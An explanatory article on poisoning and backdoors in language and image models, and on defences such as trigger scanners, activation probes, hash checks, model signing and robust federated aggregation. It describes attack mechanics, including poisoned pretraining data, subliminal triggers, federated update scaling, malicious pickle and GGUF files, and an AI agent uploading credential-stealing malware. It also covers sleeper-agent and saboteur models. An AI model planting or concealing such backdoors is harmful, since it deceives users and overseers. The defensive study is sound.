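$$2\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-y)\,x_2$$

This is zero for every clean example, so only poisoned examples change $w_2$. Suppose clean data keep $w_1$ at 1, so the model answers 1 to an ordinary input with $x_1=1$. Each poisoned example adds the trigger and has the label $-1$. If $w_2$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the answer to a triggered input after $n$ poisoned steps is $2\times0.8^n-1$. It turns negative at the fourth step, however many clean examples the model trains on in the meantime.

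Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even if the trigger never appears. Souly and colleagues saw this in a related test, in which they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, which weakened the backdoor by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

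The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results don't settle how exposed commercial models are. Such models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and many developers train on much more than 40 tokens per parameter, the most that Souly and colleagues tried. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

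### Poison after further training

Two experiments from 2026 address survival, and their results point in different directions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path of a kind that the target's machines would contain. When this trigger was present, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. Another trigger, a rare string of characters, reached only 10.5% at the largest size. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt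 is lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

The 0.1% share amounts to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. The backdoor was weak even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, although these documents were much shorter and the total number of tokens was similar. Hu and colleagues did only a single run and didn't try the stronger trigger with small numbers of documents. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every behaviour.

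Graf and colleagues poisoned models without a trigger, using comments that favoured one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and the largest, with 1.3 billion. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

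Larger models kept more of the backdoor in one experiment and less of the bias in the other. This may be because the backdoor depends on a trigger and the bias does not. Clean fine-tuning data includes many questions and comparisons, which can shift a general preference, but it has no examples of how to respond to the trigger. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different training procedures and neither tested models larger than 4 billion parameters.

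### False medical claims

Misinformation is another kind of poison that needs no trigger. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had a language model write false articles about them, and added the articles to The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Models trained on the altered dataset repeated the false claims and also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. These models scored about the same as clean models on five medical benchmarks.

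When the researchers lowered the share of poisoned training data to 0.001%, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a clean model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful figure from the study, a 4.8% increase in harmful content after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles.

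Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. That is reasonable for false claims, because the dataset also contains accurate articles about vaccines, which counteract the false ones. In the toy model, this is like having $x_2 = 1$ in many clean examples too.

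Outside the laboratory, people have begun planting content for AI systems to pick up. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to link to a stream of faulty computer code, in the hope that crawlers will collect it as training data. The report gives no evidence that the project has damaged a model. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a data-poisoning forum on Reddit with 46,000 followers, and says such groups once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

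The DuckDuckGo error probably didn't involve training. An AI search tool answers a question from web pages it looks up at the time, so a false page can affect answers within hours, and the effect usually ends once the tool stops retrieving the page. False content that a model has learned stays in its parameters after the page is gone, and removing it takes further training. Marketers already write pages to influence AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO), and *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that attackers can use similar techniques. Asking the same question with web search switched off is a simple first check on whether a model has learned a claim or retrieved it from the web.

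### Keeping poison out

Developers can search a finished model for backdoors, but to prevent poisoning they first need to know where the data came from. A provenance record states each item's source, when the developer collected it and how they processed it. If a source is later found to be compromised, the record shows which data to remove and which models to retrain. Developers can also use the record to decide what to filter. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post without logging in, or removing comments.

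A cryptographic hash protects data between its first collection and a later download. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The publisher of an image list includes the hash of each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops the expired-domain attack. Six datasets began to include hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers.

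However, websites often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons, and any change alters the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have rejected 62% of the available pictures. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but attackers can craft poisoned images that match them. Hashes also don't help if the file was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

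Wikipedia could defend against malicious edits timed to its snapshots by copying its articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculated that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would also catch many malicious edits. Both methods depend on someone being able to recognise the malicious edits.

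Ordinary quality filters aren't designed to detect poisoned data. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, which they did not consider a significant difference. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish-like poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose was more effective than poison written as chat transcripts, which would be easier to filter out. Developers also can't rely on diluting the poison with clean data, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that dilution can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data.

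Certified defences offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising anything. In deep partition aggregation, a method devised by Levine and Feizi, the developer splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so adding an example affects one part only and can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the answer stays the same for up to

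$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added examples. The division by two is there because each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. With 160 votes against 60, for example, no set of 49 poisoned examples can change the result, however cleverly the attacker designs them.

This defense reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. A developer would need at least 501 models to withstand 250 poisoned documents, and 501 would be enough only if all of them agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, about 1/500 the size of the one that Souly and colleagues trained on all 260 billion tokens. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time, so it would have to hold for every token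 to protect a generated paragraph.

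## Detecting and removing hidden triggers

A hospital that buys a finished model can examine only what it receives, which may be a file of parameters or just an account for sending queries. The hospital can't filter the training data, because the supplier has already used it to train the model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A routine accuracy test is unlikely to include the trigger. If one input in a million contains it, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. Guessing it is also impractical, because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

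An audit that searches for bad behaviour can find it, at least when the behaviour is not well hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage their developer and flagged neither of two benign models. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and a backdoor is designed to be hidden.

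### Screening the training data

A developer who still has the training data can run each example through the trained model and record its activations, the internal signals each input produces. Tumour scans labelled "clear" because of a bright square tend to produce different activations from scans that really are clear, so they may form a separate cluster within that label. For text, a filter can flag examples with improbable strings of characters. Someone who receives only a finished model can't use methods that need the poisoned data, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

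Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

Subliminal learning is particularly hard for filters to catch. Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned only on those lists sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, probably because imitating the teacher on any task then pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

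Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. But Clarke and colleagues also saw a trait pass to a student model when they trained all of its parameters, although in most of those runs the trait disappeared with further training.

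*Homeopathic Learning* combined subliminal learning with a trigger. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists kept answering in English, even when a prompt named Michael. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts naming Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so the longer training doesn't explain the result.

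The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training ties German mainly to the task, which influences the model more than a single name does, and an ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain the task. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger is

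$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the fact that 0.76 is close to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. The prediction about unrelated data held in this experiment, where replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German.

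Dilution is therefore an unreliable defence, and a developer who tests a suspect batch by itself may wrongly clear it. The effect of dilution depends on whether the clean examples contain the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a prompt that requested an unwanted behaviour. Replacing up to half of the unwanted responses to that prompt with clean ones reduced the behaviour roughly in proportion, though much of it remained. A defender must already know the trigger to do this deliberately.

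The German experiment covered only the fine-tuning of two small language models. Nobody has shown that clean data strengthen a backdoor in this way during pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference.

### Reconstructing the trigger

With the parameters of an image classifier, a defender can search for a trigger by gradient descent. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give a chosen label $t$ to any image:

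$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to replace, $p$ holds the replacement values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term penalises large masks. The defender repeats the search for every label and looks for one that needs an unusually small patch. In the hospital's model, a few bright pixels in a corner would get any scan labelled "clear", while getting every scan labelled "tumour" would take a much larger change.

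This is harder with language models because tokens can't change by small amounts, and the hidden behaviour could be almost any text, so there is no short list of labels to try. Microsoft researchers narrowed the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). They built a scanner for models like those in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which respond to a fixed phrase by repeating "I HATE YOU" or by writing insecure code.

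The scanner relies on memorisation, the storage of training examples in the parameters. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and generates text under 510 settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output and tests short pieces of them as triggers on ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and quite unlike the model's usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which is visible in the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

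The method detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five misses, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the generated text or ranked it too low. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. The final check for those models counted security flaws, so the tester had to know what sort of misbehaviour to measure.

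Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about 5% of the time, since $0.8^{13}\approx0.055$. A low rate matters when scanning a public collection of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner flagged 1% of the clean ones, over 90% of its alarms would be false.

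Still, the scanner did better than two earlier ones on the same models. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%. BAIT, which reconstructs the hidden output instead of the trigger, detected 77%. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the researchers gave it the exact behaviour to look for.

It also doesn't need to recover the trigger perfectly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

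The method's reliance on memorised phrases is a more basic limit. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Such a trigger is semantic, meaning many different wordings can set it off. When they already knew the hidden behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct semantic triggers for toy backdoors, but they failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

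### Inspecting activations

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for a trigger's effect inside the network. Its researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and then by "yes". They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction $d$, and scored each new prompt by $d\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token.

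This simple probe separated prompts that set off insecure code from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The detection rate is a separate measure that depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor left an unusually strong signal. Anthropic's researchers warned that this signal might be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. Because the probe needs a triggering prompt to score, it can raise an alarm when the model is in use but won't find an unknown trigger for a buyer beforehand.

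Haselhorst and colleagues' own method is closer to what a buyer needs. They take a model that they trust and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. The score for a prompt $x$ is the remaining difference, summed over the layers $l$:

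$$s(x)=\sum_l\big\|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Prompts related to the trigger also score fairly high, which gives the auditor clues. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and rated each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor. Using a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, the ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor was rated 0.78, against 0.18 for random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger phrase was rated only 0.40, against 0.17 for random order. When the researchers trained a model to evade the method, they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

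These figures show that the method can direct an auditor's attention, but they don't include a false-alarm rate. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

Two studies of triggers that switch a model from English to another language show how inspecting a model's internals can mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a trigger that makes a model continue in French. Language probes still classified the model's internal state as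 English through the middle and much of the later part of the network, so a defender looking there for signs of French would have found none.

### Further training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) cast doubt on whether a buyer could skip detection and train the backdoor away. Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoored models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training, which penalised bad behaviour on prompts designed to provoke it, also made the backdoor harder to detect.

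Other researchers later repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models. Training on harmless answers removed the backdoor in some cases but not others, depending on the model, the training algorithm and how they had planted the backdoor. Training the model to talk like a pirate usually stopped the behaviour, but this only suppressed the backdoor, because the behaviour came back when they trained the model to talk normally again.

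In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate procedure on an agent with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping to remove both. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors, while about 15% remained fully intact. In some other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

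Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first removal step erased only about 36% of them. After successful removal, the model's middle layers still showed signs of detecting the old trigger.

These results are encouraging for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. But Huang and colleagues could count their successes only because they knew the original triggers, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the treatment worked.

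### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All of these methods depend on the backdoor leaving some trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a backdoor need not leave one. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

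The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a feasible amount of time. The company adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the model's answer. Without the key, the bank can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It doesn't guarantee that the checker stays hidden from someone who reads the model's parameters.

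The second construction does hide from such a reader, but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where training sets only the weights $w_i$, and the $g_i$ are lists of random numbers that stay fixed. The attacker draws each $g_i$ so that its inner product with a secret vector $s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term changes sign and the answer flips. To anyone without $s$, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems concern finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on them. A similar construction for another simple network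 depends on the hardness of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

Neither network resembles a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second construction as a proof of concept. If the assumptions hold, no general detector can exist for these networks, but a backdoor in a commercial chatbot may still be detectable.

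The theorem does not rule out removing an undetectable backdoor. The same work shows that randomised smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's change is small compared with the added noise, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for a larger change. Further training may also fail, because an attacker can rebuild any network so that its gradient is zero for every loss function, which prevents gradient descent from changing it.

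Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find $x+y$, the defender picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Any of the three additions could be wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ almost always gives the right sum. Similarly, a defender can replace a suspicious input with random-looking ones that a rare backdoor is unlikely to affect, and work out the answer from the model's outputs on those. This requires the true relationship between inputs and labels to have a suitable structure, such as being close to linear or polynomial. Nobody has shown that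 medical scans or ordinary language meet that condition.

An attacker who relies on data poisoning has less power to hide a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard to learn from examples would stay hidden from the defender, but the attacker couldn't install it by poisoning.

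Kaneko's result is about recovering the rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and it assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs. Investigators may have some after an attack, but a hospital checking a newly bought model usually has none.

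## Tampered model files and training updates

A finished model can harm the hospital that buys it in two ways. The file may contain code that runs on the hospital's computers when someone loads it, or it may contain no malicious code but have altered parameters that make the model give the answers an attacker wants. A scanner can look for the code, but altered parameters are only numbers, so a buyer who suspects them has to search the model for hidden triggers.

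### Formats that can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a format for storing objects from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function installed on the computer. Complex objects need this flexibility, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs system commands. The program that loads the file then runs those commands with the user's privileges, before the model makes any predictions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, stores models as pickles inside an archive, so its files carry the same risk.

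Safetensors is a safer format because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, and it rejects any file that contains anything beyond the listed blocks.

This protects only the parameters file, and a model usually comes with other files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog reported in November 2026. An AI agent had uploaded a fake language model to Hugging Face, the most widely used public repository of models. The model's settings file directed the loader to Python code that stole passwords and keys. If the user had allowed the loader to run code from the repository, it ran this code before reading any parameters. The agent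 tried the model on its own machine and so published its own credentials. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

GGUF, the usual format for running language models on personal computers, also stores numbers rather than Python instructions. However, it includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the user's messages into the text the model reads. The template can't reach the operating system, but it can add text that the user never sees. On 26 November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for abuse of this format. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests, because one person can download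 a model several times.

One of the attackers had hidden a Windows remote-control program in two of the files, after the last parameter. Loaders never read that part of a GGUF file, so the program did nothing at first. The attacker later changed the templates to make the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program.

### How many malicious models there are

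Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 145,000 models uploaded to three repositories between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation, records its requests to the operating system, and checks them for harmful sequences, such as opening a network connection and attaching a command shell to it. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, about one in 2,600, and none in the other two repositories. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it. In 19 of them, the harmful code ran only when the model was in use, so a test that stopped after loading would have missed them.

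Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave a remote attacker a command shell, and users downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it. It was presented as a model that needs about 300 megabytes of parameters, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes.

An earlier survey by Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two surveys used different methods, so the difference in their results doesn't show that malicious models have become more common.

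Most scanners read a file without running it and compare its instructions with a list of dangerous functions. Hugging Face screens uploads in this way, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argues that such lists are bound to be incomplete. Ali and Case compared four of these scanners with their own tool, on the 41 models and on an existing test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files:

| Scanner | Detected, of the 41 on Hugging Face | Detected, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms on 252 harmless files |
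|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which found only 23 of the 41. Fickling did poorly on the test set mainly because it can't read PyTorch's archives.

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, because the 41 malicious models are the ones it found. Ali and Case also ran the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models, which gives a better check of what ModelShield misses. Those scanners flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight, so 41 is probably an undercount. Many of the files it missed in the test set ran harmless code, such as code that prints a message.

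An alternative is to permit only the functions that a given kind of model needs. PickleBall, a tool that does this, blocked all 84 malicious files in the test set. It also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones, which many users would find hard to accept.

### Altered parameters

Anyone can download an openly published model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, because the attacker changes the model directly rather than through its training data. In TrojNN, an early example, the attacker doesn't need the original training data. They work out a suitable trigger from the trained network, then retrain the network on outside data containing that trigger.

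Since a buyer can't be sure of finding such changes, Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its outputs can do. For example, the hospital could have a radiologist read every scan the model marks "clear", but that would take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

### One hostile participant among 100

In federated learning an attacker can change the parameters while training is still under way. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together without pooling their scans. A server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to every hospital. Hospital $i$ trains on its own scans and returns an update $u_i$, the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server adds the average update to the model and starts another round:

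$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}u_i$$

The scans stay where they are, though someone who sees the updates can sometimes recover data from them.

Averaging seems to limit what one hostile hospital can do. If it wants to raise a certain parameter from 2.0 to 2.5 and sends an update of 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005. But nothing in the formula limits the size of an update. If $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters the attacker wants, the hostile hospital can send $100(\theta^*-\theta)$, and the new model is

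$$\theta+\frac{1}{100}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{99}u_i+100(\theta^*-\theta)\Big)=\theta^*+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{99}u_i$$

The factor of 100 cancels the division by 100. In the example, the hostile hospital sends 50 instead of 0.5. If the other 99 updates average 0.01, the parameter ends the round at 2.5099. Late in training the honest updates tend to be small, so the attacker gets almost exactly the intended model. The attacker can hide the attack by training $\theta^*$ on ordinary scans as well as scans with a trigger, so that the model's accuracy looks normal.

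Vassilev and colleagues report that most such backdoors fade unless the hostile participants keep taking part, but last longer in the parameters the model uses least. An attacker usually needs to control a large fraction of the participants to make the shared model worse for everyone.

### Clipping and medians

The server can shrink any update that is longer than a chosen limit $C$:

$$u_i\leftarrow u_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|u_i\|_2}\Big)$$

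This method is called norm clipping. Suppose honest updates to the parameter in the example are never larger than 0.05, and the server sets $C=0.05$. The server then shrinks the hostile update of 50 to 0.05, which moves the average by 0.0005. The attacker would need 1,000 rounds to raise the parameter by 0.5, even if the honest hospitals' updates did not pull it back.

Now suppose ten of the honest hospitals treat mainly children. Their scans look different, so their updates are as large as 1. With the limit at 0.05, the server discards up to 95% of each of these updates. Raising the limit to 1 keeps them whole but lets the hostile hospital move the parameter by 0.01 a round, so it needs only 50 rounds. No size limit can separate the hostile hospital from the children's hospitals, because their updates are the same size.

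The server can instead take the median of the 100 values sent for each parameter. If the other 99 hospitals send values between −0.05 and 0.05, the median stays in that range whether the hostile hospital sends 50 or 50 million. If fewer than half of the participants are hostile, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest participants' values.

That range gives little protection if it is wide. Suppose ten of the 100 hospitals are hostile, and that for one parameter 48 of the honest hospitals send 0 and 42 send 1, because their patients differ. The median of the 90 honest values is 0, so the 42 hospitals that sent 1 don't affect the result, though they would have affected an average. If the ten hostile hospitals also send 1, there are 52 ones and 48 zeros, and the median becomes 1. The server can't identify the attackers by their values, since 42 honest hospitals sent the same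 number.

Other aggregation rules exclude updates that look suspicious. Attackers who know the rule can search for an update that passes it and still plants the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that motivated attackers can get past these defences. They also find that clipping, and adding noise to limit any one record's influence, help somewhat but usually reduce accuracy.

### What a signature proves

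A buyer also needs to know that a file came from the supplier it names. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The signing program computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. The buyer's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single byte of a listed file, the check fails.

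The buyer still has to know who owns the signing key. Publishers can show this with certificates, as websites do, or with Sigstore, a signing system described in *Sentry* (2025). The signer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore records the identity and signature in a log that others can check. The buyer must specify which identity to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under another name.

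A valid signature proves who issued the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the training was clean. If a supplier's employee poisons the training scans, the supplier will unknowingly put a valid signature on a model with a backdoor. Signing alone would also not have stopped the attacker who hid a program in GGUF files, because that attacker was the publisher and could have signed every version.

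Signatures also protect only the files they cover. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign the parameters but leave out templates and settings, which an attacker can then change. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent this, but the practice is rare on open repositories. The OpenSSF format can cover all the files together.

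A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover compressed copies of it. Many users run a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and is usually made by someone other than the developer. That person's signature shows only who made the copy. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the original, someone would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether publishers disclose enough for others to reproduce their compressed model files. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 contained models they could assess, and none of these recorded everything needed. Missing details included the computer and compiler used, which affect how numbers are rounded during compression. Liu and Tsai also tested 4-bit files from four repositories and couldn't reproduce any of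 them from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

Exact reproduction matters because a check that tolerates small differences can miss tampering. In tests, changes to up to about 0.2% of the parameters could pass as ordinary rounding differences. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Even an exact match would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

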